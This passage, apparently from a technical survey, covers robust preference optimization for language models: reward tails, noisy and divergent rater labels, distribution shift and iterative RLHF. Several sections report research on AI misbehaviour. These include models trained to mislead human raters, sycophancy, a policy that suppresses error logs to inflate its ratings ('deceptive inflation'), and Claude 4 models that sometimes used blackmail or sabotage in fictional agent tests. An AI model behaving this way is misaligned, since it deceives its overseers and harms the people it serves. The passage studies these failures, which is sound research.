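This helps explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Either the errors had heavy tails or they depended on quality. Kwa and colleagues favour the second explanation. The patterns that Eisenstein and colleagues found also fit it, since a change in length or format that raises an answer's score may also lower its quality.

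### Evidence on the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, as did the Pythia-based model's scores for 30,000 random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

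They also searched directly for strings that Starling would score very highly. A policy that wrote the best of these strings 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points of reward. Its KL divergence would have been 13.35, because the Llama model was so unlikely to write that string. With a heavy-tailed reward, a policy could have gained far more for the same divergence. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings, and the tests measured the reward rather than its error. A light-tailed reward makes a heavy-tailed error unlikely but does not exclude it, since extreme errors and extreme true rewards could cancel.

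Later measurements have not settled the matter. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the tails of reward scores for 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses to each, and reports that they range from light to heavy. But it first rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1, and it calls a tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum. That is nearly the opposite of what concerned Kwa and colleagues, which was rare responses with enormous scores.

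*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily such estimates can mislead. A classifier's toxicity scores for four language models seemed to have very heavy tails, but three of the four fits failed a standard check, and the tails only looked heavy because scores piled up just below the maximum of 1. After a transformation that removed the maximum, all four tails looked light. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input also seemed to change the tail substantially, but with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to a thirtieth of its size. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates were stable in this way.

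The scale of the scores affects training because the policy optimizes the numbers it receives. Zhang and colleagues found that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they had to create heavy tails by transforming the scores or attacking the reward model. In those tests, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the learned reward more closely in line with the gold reward than a KL penalty did.

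Developers can remove heavy tails by capping the reward. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can introduce error when large differences in reward are real, as with the profits of a stock-trading system. A cap also doesn't remove moderate errors that reward models share. In the example of the worthless response, no score exceeded 1.8, yet with β = 0.1 the policy still lost almost all of its true reward.

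## Random, mixed and mistaken human judgements

Five reward models can share an error because they all learned it from the same raters. The pessimism proofs allow for inconsistent raters, since under the Bradley-Terry formula a response whose reward is one point higher still loses 27% of its comparisons. But the proofs assume that every choice follows this formula for a single true reward r*. Real raters sometimes mislabel a pair, want different things, or believe something false about a response.

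### Random label errors

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) studies the mildest of these problems, in which people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, but each recorded label is then reversed at random with a probability α below one half, called the flip rate. Let ℓ₊ be the DPO loss for a pair with its original label and ℓ₋ the loss with the label reversed. On average over the flips, plain DPO minimizes (1 − α)ℓ₊ + αℓ₋ instead of ℓ₊.

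Their remedy subtracts some of the loss for the opposite label. For each recorded pair, the corrected loss is

[(1 − α) · (loss for the recorded label) − α · (loss for the opposite label)] / (1 − 2α).

With probability 1 − α the label is the original one, and the numerator is (1 − α)ℓ₊ − αℓ₋. With probability α the label is reversed, and the numerator is (1 − α)ℓ₋ − αℓ₊. The average numerator is therefore

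(1 − α)²ℓ₊ − α(1 − α)ℓ₋ + α(1 − α)ℓ₋ − α²ℓ₊ = (1 − 2α)ℓ₊,

and dividing by 1 − 2α leaves ℓ₊. On average, the corrected loss on noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on clean ones.

This works only if the developers know the flip rate, α. Suppose a response really wins 90% of its comparisons with another, and a flip rate of 20% lowers the recorded share to 74%. Developers who assume a flip rate of a will estimate the true share as (0.74 − a)/(1 − 2a).

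| Assumed flip rate | Estimated share of wins | Estimated lead in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (plain DPO) | 74% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.4 |
| 20% (correct) | 90% | 2.2 |
| 25% | 98% | 3.9 |
| 30% | 110% | no finite value |

Assuming too low a rate understates the lead but still puts the better response first. Assuming too high a rate exaggerates the lead, and above 26% the loss has no minimum, so training can widen the lead indefinitely. If the rate is uncertain, it is safer to guess low.

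Something similar can happen even with the correct rate, because most datasets contain only one label per pair. For a single pair, the corrected loss falls without limit as the model grows more confident in the recorded label. Only contrary labels on similar pairs limit that confidence, and a large network may be able to fit each pair separately, which would remove the limit. The theorem avoids the problem by requiring the parameters to stay within a fixed bound.

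For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, the bound on the shortfall grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2α), where α is the flip rate. To keep the same bound, developers need 1/(1 − 2α)² times as many comparisons, which is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%. The proof also requires the reference policy's responses to vary in every feature direction, and its constant depends on the worst-covered policy in the class, so the guarantee does not protect against poor coverage.

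Chowdhury and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons, with 40% of the labels flipped at random, to train GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward. Plain DPO scored 0.88. The corrected version, which subtracts some of the opposite label's loss, scored 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. Conservative DPO, a popular heuristic that adds some of that loss instead, scored 0.83. Its lower score is unsurprising because adding the opposite loss has the same effect as flipping more labels.

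Nobody knows the flip rate in Anthropic's dialogue data. Of the four values tried, 10% worked best. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the corrected loss raised the win rate over the starting model by 51 percent, compared with 46 percent for plain DPO. The advantage was much smaller than in the film-review test, where the errors had exactly the form that the proof assumes.

### Hedging over the label probabilities

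Instead of assuming a flip rate, one can build an uncertainty set around each label. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, do this in a method called DPO-PRO. It starts from an estimate q of the probability that people prefer the first response, which might come from several votes or from a language model acting as judge. The true probability p may be anywhere that satisfies

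|p − q| ≤ √(ρ · q(1 − q)),

where ρ sets the size of the set. Training minimizes the DPO loss for the least favourable p. That p is always at one end of the range, so the method needs no search and costs almost nothing extra.

Take ρ = 0.1. If q = 0.7, p can lie between about 0.56 and 0.84, and the best the policy can do is to act as if q were 0.56. If q = 0.6, the range runs from 0.45 to 0.75. It includes 0.5, so the policy does best by not learning any preference at all. In general, the policy ignores every pair for which q lies within

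½ · √(ρ/(1 + ρ))

of one half. For ρ = 0.1 this means every pair with q between 35% and 65%.

In the main test, Kim and colleagues used a reward model to supply the true probabilities for a set of general chat prompts, and mixed in flips at a rate they did not give to the methods. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini judged the trained model's answers better than the dataset's preferred answers. DrDPO, an earlier method, allows for errors in the whole data distribution, including the prompts and responses.

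| Method | No flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| DrDPO | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

DPO-PRO is behind with 30% flips and ahead with 60%, and the arithmetic above suggests why. Flips at 30% compress all the probabilities to between 0.3 and 0.7 but leave the better response ahead, so the weak preferences that DPO-PRO discards are still correct. Flips at 60% reverse the majority on every pair and compress the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6. With ρ = 0.1, the robust loss then ignores every pair, so DPO-PRO's advantage at 60% probably comes from learning less from the reversed preferences.

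The paper's text also says that DPO-PRO beats both alternatives at every noise level when a reward model does the scoring, but in its figures both alternatives do better at 30% noise. A second paper on the method, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), corrects this.

Both papers also apply DPO-PRO to a maternal health programme in India, where health workers can phone only some of the enrolled mothers each week. The language model turns instructions such as "focus on young mothers with low incomes" into a formula for allocating the calls. In the first paper, which used a Llama model, DPO-PRO had a win rate of 64% and DPO 45%, as scored by a judge model with 30% of the preference labels flipped. In the second, which used a smaller Phi model, the rates were 14.4% and 13.8% for the same ρ. By a measure based on human-designed formulas, DPO-PRO was ahead with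 and without flips, but every method scored higher with flips than without, so the labels were probably noisy before any were flipped.

DPO-PRO's guarantee applies to the worst-case training loss over the set and does not by itself limit how much true reward is lost. The guarantee also needs graded labels, because with only one vote per pair, q is 0 or 1, the set shrinks to a single point, and DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO.

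### Raters who want different things

Opposite labels can both be right when raters have different tastes, unlike flipped labels, which are errors. Suppose half the raters value responses a, b and c at 2, 0 and −2 points, and the other half value all three equally. Each rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula. In the pooled data, a beats b 69% of the time, and b beats c equally often. A single Bradley-Terry model would predict that a beats c 83% of the time, but the actual figure is 74%. No single reward fits all three numbers, so realizability fails however large the network is.

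Pooling judgements from different groups can even produce a cycle. Suppose three groups of equal size rank the responses a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, with neighbouring responses three points apart. In the pooled data, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each 64% of the time.

Pooling comparisons from different raters can also hide how strongly a minority objects. Suppose 80% of raters find response a one point better than b, and the other 20% find it ten points worse. Then a wins 58% of comparisons, and training favours it, although b is better by 1.2 points on average. If the minority found a only five points worse, a would win 59%. The logistic curve is nearly flat for large differences, so the win rate is almost the same whether the objection is strong or extreme.

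Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how bad this can get in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume each user's choices follow that user's own Bradley-Terry model, where a larger t means choices depend more sharply on utility. (They write t as β, but it is not the penalty weight.) A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the learned policy achieves. For large t, standard reinforcement learning and DPO have a distortion of at least about t, even without a KL constraint. With a KL constraint, distortion can grow exponentially in t or be unbounded, depending on which pairs people compare.

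Nash learning looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Its distortion is about t/2, and Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the worst case. Nash learning would still pick a in the example with the minority, since a beats b. The remaining loss occurs because the comparisons do not record how much each person cares.

One form of disagreement is easier to handle. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that all raters share one reward but differ in reliability. A rater with characteristics x prefers the first response with probability

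σ( s(x) · [r*(first) − r*(second)] ).

When the better response leads by one point, a careful rater with s = 2 picks it 88% of the time, and a careless one with s = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. Doubling every s and halving every reward would predict the same choices, so part of s must be fixed in advance. The algorithm alternates between improving its estimates of the rewards and of the reliabilities. It also provides confidence intervals for the rewards, and a pessimistic version of best-of-n picks the response with the highest lower bound.

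The proof requires linear rewards, a starting point close to the truth and only weak interaction between the two sets of estimates. It also assumes a single true reward. If one group of raters has tastes opposite to the rest, the model can fit them only with a negative s, which treats their preferences as mistakes.

### Two chances to be right

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward with the share of comparisons that a policy's responses would win against the reference policy's. This share is defined even when preferences form cycles. One way to estimate it from old comparisons is to fit a model of people's preferences and use its predictions. Another is to reweight the recorded choices by π/π_ref, which requires knowing the policy that wrote the responses. The doubly robust method starts with the preference model's prediction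 and corrects it with the reweighted data.

Suppose the reference policy writes a and b equally often, and people prefer a to b 80% of the time. A policy that always writes a ties in half its comparisons with the reference policy and wins 80% of the rest, so its win rate is 65%, counting a tie as half a win. A preference model that wrongly puts a's chance against b at 60% predicts a win rate of 55%. The correction adds the missing 10 points because a beats b more often in the recorded choices than the model predicts.

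Suppose the developers also believe that the reference policy writes a only 40% of the time. The weight on a is then 25% too large and the correction adds 12.5 points, for an estimate of 67.5%. The remaining error of 2.5 points is the product of the two mistakes, 10 points times 25%, so it would be zero if either mistake were zero. The theorem for training has the same structure. The trained policy's shortfall from the best policy in the class approaches zero as data accumulate and the KL penalty shrinks, if either the preference model or the reference policy is right.

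The theorem assumes that π/π_ref stays below a fixed limit for every policy in the class. This is the strong kind of coverage that pessimism was meant to avoid. The ratios can be enormous for language models, so in practice the method caps them, which reintroduces some error. The method also targets a win rate rather than average welfare, so in the example with the objecting minority, it would correctly estimate that *a* wins and choose it.

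In summarization tests, GPT-4o preferred the method's summaries to those of seven DPO variants, with win rates from 57.5% to 98.5%. The highest was against IPO, which in theory has the same target, so the IPO baseline may have been badly tuned. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the version with a Bradley-Terry preference model won 57% of comparisons with PPO and was about level with DPO.

### Why covering one policy is no longer enough

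Huang and colleagues go beyond measuring a policy only against the reference policy and study Nash learning, which seeks a policy that no other policy beats on average. They prove that good coverage of such a policy is not enough to find it. With a Bradley-Terry reward, by contrast, χPO needs good coverage of only the comparator policy.

The proof uses one prompt and four responses, a, b, c and d. The reference policy produces a and b half the time each, and never produces c or d. In any comparison between two of a, b and c, each response is preferred half the time. How often d is preferred to the others depends on which of two possible cases holds.

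| Match | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a against d | coin toss | d always wins |
| b against d | d always wins | coin toss |
| c against d | c always wins | d always wins |

Always writing a is unbeatable in world 1, and always writing b is unbeatable in world 2. Both policies have a coverage coefficient of only 2. But raters never see d, so the data look the same in both worlds, and no method can identify the unbeatable policy from them.

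Mixing the responses does not solve the problem. Let a policy write the four responses with probabilities A, B, C and D, and let a challenger's margin be its chance of winning minus its chance of losing. In world 1, the challenger d has a margin of B − C and the challenger c has a margin of D. The larger of these is at least (B − C + D)/2. In world 2, d has a margin of A + C. Adding the two gives at least

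(B − C + D)/2 + A + C = ½ + A/2,

because the four probabilities add up to one. So in at least one of the worlds some challenger has a margin of ¼ or more, which means it wins at least 62.5% of comparisons if ties count as half. The trained policy may depend on the data, but the data have the same distribution in both worlds, so the result also holds on average over datasets of any size. Huang and colleagues reach a smaller constant by a slightly different route.

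A Bradley-Terry reward would rule out this example. If a and b tie, they have the same reward, so d must do equally well against both. Comparisons between familiar responses then determine how they would compare against an unfamiliar one. Without such a reward, the results against each possible opponent have to be measured separately.

Huang and colleagues also describe an iterative version of χPO, which fits a preference model and then repeatedly trains the policy against its own previous version, with the χ² penalty. They show that it works if, whatever policy it produces, the data cover a challenger nearly as strong as the strongest one. This condition is weaker than covering every policy, but developers cannot easily check it, because the strongest challenger may be a response that nobody has compared.

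### Raters who make the same mistake

In all these results, the raters' preferences define success, at least after averaging or correction. If many raters make the same mistake, a method can estimate their preferences perfectly and still choose the wrong response.

Suppose a correct answer is worth half a point more than a wrong one, but the wrong one is so persuasive that 60% of raters prefer it. Under the earlier rule, an uncertainty set contains every reward whose log-probability is within two units of the best fit's. The set for the wrong answer's lead then shrinks as follows.

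| Comparisons | Range for the wrong answer's lead | Contains the true value, −0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.87 to 1.80 | yes |
| 100 | 0.00 to 0.82 | no |
| 1,000 | 0.28 to 0.54 | no |
| 10,000 | 0.36 to 0.45 | no |

More data makes the method more confident in the wrong answer. A Kalman filter has the same problem with a sensor that always reads two degrees high, because it averages away random noise but not the offset. The correction for flipped labels doesn't help either. Flips would raise the wrong answer's share of votes from the 38% it should get to 60% only if the flip rate on this pair were 91%, whatever the average rate across the dataset. DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 would ignore a 60% majority, but not an 80% one.

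Training can make such mistakes more common by rewarding answers that persuade people, whether or not they are correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, then gave people between three and ten minutes to judge each answer. People approved more of the models' answers after training, but the answers were correct no more often than before. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

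This evidence has since weakened. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) reported bugs in the code that made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no support for the original claim. They did not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

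### Raters who see only part of what happened

Careful raters can also go wrong, because they may not see everything a model did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model an evaluator who sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and rates the average outcome under that belief.

Suppose an assistant installs software and the evaluator sees only the log. One policy succeeds 80% of the time and shows an error message whenever it fails. Another succeeds 70% of the time but suppresses error messages, so its log is always clean. If the evaluator believes that a clean log means a 90% chance of success and an error message means failure, the first policy gets an average rating of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the second gets 0.9. Training on these ratings selects the worse policy. An evaluator who knew how each policy behaved would give them average ratings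 of 0.8 and 0.7.

Lang and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If a policy is optimal for the evaluator's impressions but not for the true outcome, it must lead the evaluator to overestimate its results more than a truly optimal policy would, to underestimate them less, or both. They call the first effect deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification, where a policy accepts worse results to show off good behaviour, for instance by producing long logs that nobody needs.

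Developers who know exactly what evaluators see and believe can sometimes infer the true reward, but even perfect knowledge of this kind may not be enough. The evaluator's rating of 0.9 for a clean log could come from someone who values success at 1 and a hidden failure at 0, or from someone who values both at 0.9. More ratings of clean logs cannot distinguish these two cases, so a pessimistic method would have to allow for both.

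In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Lang and Forré relax the requirement to know the evaluator's beliefs exactly. A model that can cover the possible beliefs is enough, provided that the feedback still determines the reward. They make a preliminary proposal to take such a model from the internal representations of a language model.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) changes the feedback instead, by having evaluators rate advice only after they see a simulation of what happens when a user follows it. A shop assistant that falsely claims a television has some feature may get a good rating at the time of sale, but not after the buyer has taken the television home. In simulated shopping, restaurant and course-advice tasks, training on these delayed ratings produced more helpful models than training on immediate ones. The method depends on the harm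 showing up in the simulation, so it offers little protection against mistakes that stay hidden until after the simulation ends.

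## Situations that the preference data do not contain

Preference data cover only the situations that someone thought to include. The guarantees so far assume that the model will receive prompts from the same distribution as the data, but users' requests change and developers give models new kinds of work.

Distributionally robust training relaxes this assumption by placing the uncertainty set around the data distribution instead of the learned reward. If D is the distribution of the training data, the method looks for the model with the smallest value of

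max over D′ of (average loss under D′), with distance(D′, D) ≤ ρ.

The loss can be a reward model's loss or the DPO loss. The radius ρ sets the size of the set, but the choice of distance determines which new situations the set contains.

### What each distance admits

Total variation distance is the share of probability that has to move to turn D into D′. A ball of radius 0.1 around D therefore contains every distribution made by moving at most a tenth of the probability, and that tenth can go anywhere, including to a prompt that never occurs in training.

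The KL and χ² divergences don't allow this. If a prompt has probability p under D and q under D′, it contributes q·log(q/p) to the KL divergence and ½(q − p)²/p to the χ² divergence. Both terms are infinite when p is zero and q is not, so no ball of finite radius contains such a D′. Prompts that are rare in training stay fairly rare. The table gives the highest probability a single prompt can have in a ball of radius 0.1.

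| Probability in training | Total variation | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 2.3% | 0.46% |
| 1 in 100 million | 10% | 0.8% | 0.0045% |
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The χ² divergence worked well as a penalty on policies because it kept them close to the data, but for the same reason it protects poorly against prompts that the data don't contain.

Wasserstein distance measures how far probability moves between two distributions. Suppose that each prompt has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its text, and that moving a prompt contributes half the squared distance between its old and new embeddings, weighted by the prompt's probability. A radius of 0.1 then allows every prompt to move by about 0.45, or one prompt in 500 to move by 10. This allows new prompts, but only within the limits set by embedding distance, which may not reflect the differences that matter for behaviour.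 "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a python?" share most of their words but mean different things. A request typed to a chatbot can also have different consequences when the same words are given to a model that can delete files.

A set can also contain a new prompt that the training method cannot use, because training needs judged pairs of responses and nobody has judged responses to prompts outside the data. In practice, the methods either reweight the recorded comparisons or alter them slightly.

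### Reweighting the recorded comparisons

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses total variation to measure distance. At each training step, the algorithm draws a batch of comparisons, finds the weights within distance ρ of equal weights that give the highest loss, and updates the model with them. In a batch of ten with ρ = 0.2, the two comparisons with the lowest loss drop to zero weight, and the one with the highest loss goes from 10% to 30%.

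In one experiment, reward models with 2 billion parameters were trained on 400,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Average accuracy was 72.3% with ordinary training. With robust training it was 72.9% at ρ = 0.2, but fell to 61.0% at ρ = 0.4 and 46.4% at ρ = 1.0. A ball of radius 1 contains every distribution, so at ρ = 1.0 each update depends on the single hardest comparison in the batch, which may well be mislabelled. The gain at ρ = 0.2 is about the size of the standard errors, which are 0.4 and 0.5 points. At that setting, accuracy on reasoning rose from 66.8% to 71.4%, but accuracy on difficult chats fell from 45.0% to 42.5%.

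The best robust versions of DPO scored higher than plain DPO on both outside test sets, with 70.6% against 69.2% on HHH-Alignment and 64.4% against 61.1% on MT-Bench, though the best value of ρ differed between the two. But accuracy on held-out comparisons from the training dataset also rose with every increase in ρ, from 60.9% to 64.5%. Protection against other distributions should lower accuracy on the original one, so some of the improvement probably has little to do with distribution shift and may come from the extra training on hard comparisons.

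The theorem for training policies does not cover new prompts, because it assumes that every prompt has at least some minimum probability in the training distribution. It also assumes that the adversary leaves every prompt in a batch with some minimum weight. But under total variation, the easiest prompt loses all its weight once the radius ρ reaches 1/n for a batch of n. With a batch of 64, that happens at ρ = 0.016, which is below the smallest radius that Mandal and colleagues tested, 0.1.

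*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) develops a KL version of DPO (KLDPO) and a Wasserstein version (WDPO). The least favourable distribution in a KL ball again reweights the recorded comparisons, this time in proportion to exp(loss/τ), where a smaller τ corresponds to a larger ball. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues used τ = 0.005 for several of their larger models. Taken literally, the formula then gives a comparison about 500 million times the weight of another whose loss is 0.1 lower.

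For WDPO, Xu and colleagues replace the search over distributions with a penalty of ρ times the typical size of the loss's gradient with respect to the example. The penalty is large when a small change in a comparison would change the loss a lot. The result that justifies this shortcut requires the radius to shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is now the number of comparisons, but the gap between the training data and what users will ask does not shrink as developers collect more of the same data.

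Xu and colleagues' theorems bound how far the trained parameters are from those that minimize the worst-case loss, but not how much true reward is lost. With n comparisons, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for plain DPO, so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons instead of 4. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis would close that gap.

The theorems also require good coverage under every distribution in the set, meaning that the compared responses must differ in every feature direction. This condition is strong because a KL ball of radius 0.7 contains the training distribution restricted to any half of the data. If the responses in some half never differ in their use of tools, for example, the condition fails.

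In one test, Xu and colleagues trained small models on preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then evaluated them as the preference shifted towards anger. Plain DPO did best near the training mixture and got worse as the mixture changed, while both robust versions stayed fairly stable. In another test, they trained on pairs of quality scores from a reward model called ArmoRM and evaluated on five scores, three of which had not been used in training. The robust versions did better on all five.

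The largest gains came on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of general ability tests. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KLDPO (τ = 0.005) scored 24% on hard mathematics and 72% on following instructions, while the same model trained with DPO scored 3% and 62%. But the DPO baseline was unusually weak. In *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026), the same Llama model scored 19.5% and 75.4% after DPO training on preferences from the same reward model, though with a different procedure. Much of KLDPO's apparent advantage may therefore come from damage this particular DPO run did to the model.

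### Separating three kinds of shift

A ball around the whole data distribution doesn't distinguish between a change in who is asking, what they ask and what they prefer. Jian and Yang give each its own set, much as structured uncertainty in control separates errors that enter at different points. In their method, TPO, the adversary can

- change the proportions of different groups in the data, within a total variation ball;
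- move the prompts' embeddings, within a Wasserstein ball;
- reverse a limited share of the labels, which keeps the model from becoming too confident in any of them.

The adversary can change a prompt but not the pair of responses that goes with it. The label also stays the same, except for the limited reversals allowed. This makes sense if the new prompt is a paraphrase, but not if it calls for a different kind of answer.

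The algorithm also covers fewer shifts than the set allows. The Wasserstein ball limits the average squared distance that prompts move, so an adversary could leave 99% of them alone and move the rest ten times as far as it could move all of them equally. The algorithm instead limits how far each prompt can move, so it never trains against a few prompts moved very far.

Jian and Yang tested the method on texts labelled by emotion. They changed the proportions of six groups that a clustering algorithm had found, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, and changed the mixture of two reward functions behind the preferences. They also made all three changes at once. The table shows how often models with half a billion parameters ranked the preferred response higher.

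| Shift | DPO | WDPO | TPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 84.9% | 87.0% |
| Group proportions | 81.8% | 82.7% | 84.6% |
| Synonyms in prompts | 83.2% | 85.1% | 85.5% |
| Preferences | 82.9% | 84.0% | 85.4% |
| All three | 82.6% | 84.2% | 85.3% |

WDPO shows the usual trade-off, losing two points when nothing shifts and gaining one to two points otherwise. TPO avoids the loss. Allowing only the prompts to move gave 84.4% under the combined shift, about two thirds of TPO's improvement over DPO. For the group with the lowest accuracy, TPO raised accuracy under the combined shift from 76.4% to 79.9%.

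The pattern did not hold for every model. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, TPO was again the most accurate on average, but WDPO was less accurate than plain DPO in all five conditions. The shifts are also mild, since synonyms do not change what a prompt means and the regrouped data contain only groups that were present in training.

### Averages and rare failures

Even when the prompts come from the expected distribution, a bound on average reward can allow serious failures. If a policy loses 1 point on one prompt in 10,000 and nothing on the rest, its average falls by only 0.0001. A model that answers a million prompts a day would then fail 100 times a day. A guarantee with ε = 0.01 would permit 10,000 such failures a day.

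In principle, a guarantee over a total variation ball is much stricter. The adversary can put at least ρ of the weight on the prompt with the largest loss. If losses are never negative, the worst-case average loss is therefore at least ρ times that largest loss, so keeping the worst-case average below ε keeps the loss on every prompt below ε/ρ. With ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the loss on every prompt would be below 0.1. H-infinity control similarly limits amplification at the worst frequency rather than average amplification.

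The worst prompt is hard to find. An engineer can measure a loop's response across a range of frequencies, but nobody can try every prompt. A batch of 64 comparisons has a 0.6% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10,000. In the other batches, the adversary has no failure to put weight on. With ρ = 0.1, the true worst-case average is about 0.1, while the batch estimates average about 0.0007.

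Mandal and colleagues state that the estimate from a batch of n comparisons comes within about √(log n / n) of the true worst case. This bound can't hold for all distributions, because for any n, a failure can be so rare that nearly every batch contains no example of it. The gap then stays near ρ times the size of the loss. A theorem of this kind needs a limit on how rare a failure can be, like the minimum prompt probability in their policy theorem.

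Testing a finished model has the same problem. To show with 95% confidence that failures occur less than once in 10,000 prompts, developers need about 30,000 tests with no failures. The test prompts also have to come from the same distribution as the prompts the model will receive in use.

### When the policy writes the next round's data

Training can change the data distribution if developers refit the reward model to new comparisons of the current policy's responses. The policy then influences the reward model that will train it next, so errors in one can carry over to the other and back again. Preference optimization most closely resembles feedback control in this setting.

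A small example can become unstable. Let h be the extra length of a policy's answers compared with the reference policy's, and let the true reward be h − h²/2. Longer answers are then better up to h = 1 and worse beyond that. The reward model can represent only a straight line, b·h. In each round, developers compare the policy's current answers with the reference policy's and refit the slope, which gives b = 1 − h/2. The policy then maximizes b·h − βh²/2, where the last term stands in for the KL penalty, and so moves to

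h = (1 − previous h/2) / β.

With a penalty weight of β = 1, a policy that starts at 1.2 moves to 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, and settles at 0.67. With β = 0.25, it moves to 1.6, 0.8, 2.4, −0.8 and 5.6, and the swings keep growing. Each round multiplies the policy's distance from its resting point by −1/(2β), so the loop is unstable whenever β is below 0.5. Lowering β acts like raising a controller's gain. The reward model fits its newest comparisons perfectly in every round, so its accuracy on them does not show that the loop is unstable.

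Averaging each new slope with the previous one stops the swings at β = 0.25. The length then settles at 1.33, which is still too long. The policy that best balances true reward against this penalty has h = 0.8. The loop doesn't reach this policy because the policy is optimized as if the slope were fixed, although its answers determine the slope.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this omission for general reward models. They treat repeated training as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by fitting the labels on the policy's responses. When the policy's parameters θ change, the learned reward it can expect changes for two reasons:

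total effect = effect of θ with the reward model fixed + effect of θ through the refitted reward model.

Standard training uses only the first term. Gauthier and colleagues call the second the steering term. In the length example, the steering term equals −h/2. Including it gives h = 1/(1 + β), which is the value of 0.8 that the loop did not reach.

Letting a policy take account of its influence on its own reward model is harmless in the simplest case, even though the policy is still maximizing learned reward and not true reward. Suppose the reward model learns from accurate numerical ratings by least squares and can add a constant to all its scores. After refitting, the model's average error on the policy's own responses is zero, so the policy can raise its expected learned reward only by raising its true reward.

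The exact steering term is too expensive to compute for a large network. Gauthier and colleagues approximate it by a correction for each response, proportional to

−(learned reward − true reward) × (sensitivity of the learned reward to its parameters)².

This lowers the scores of overrated responses and raises those of underrated ones. Because it requires the true reward, the paper also proposes a "lookahead" version that uses the change in a response's score between the two most recent reward models. A score that has just fallen counts as a sign that the response is still overrated.

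In a simulation with ten adjustable quantities and a known true reward, the standard method approached the best setting and then drifted away, while the corrected method, which had access to the true reward, reached it. Gauthier and colleagues also found that collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and that a larger one could greatly improve the standard method. This failure of realizability resembles that of the adaptive controllers that became unstable because their plant model left out fast dynamics.

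They then trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 rounds, with another language model supplying the preferences. An automatic judge compared the finished models' answers to 817 questions that test truthfulness. Leaving out ties, the version with access to the preference-giving model during selection beat the standard method 63% of the time, and the lookahead version beat it 55% of the time. Only the lookahead result is a fair comparison, because the other version could consult the preference-giving model about each candidate response. The lookahead version won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374, so counting each tie as half a win lowers its rate to 52.5%. The comparison also doesn't show whether the standard model had collapsed or was slightly worse throughout.

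The theory assumes that developers refit the reward model almost fully before each policy update and that there is a single best fit. Large neural networks do not generally have a single best fit. No theorem here gives a counterpart of the stability margin, such as a limit on how wrong the reward model's form can be before repeated training drifts.

### How alignment training carries over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, gives some idea of what happens when a model meets a kind of situation that its training left out. In its fictional test scenarios, a model working as an agent (using tools on its own to carry out a task) could advance its goal by blackmail or sabotage. Models from the Claude 4 family sometimes did so.

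Kutasov and colleagues attribute this largely to a gap in the training data. The great majority of the data meant to make Claude 4 helpful and harmless consisted of chats without tool use, which had been enough for models that people used mainly for chatting. Agent tasks break the assumption that prompts in training and use come from the same distribution. A KL or χ² ball around such data would give these tasks little weight or none. A total variation ball could give them more, but the data would contain few or no relevant comparisons to reweight.

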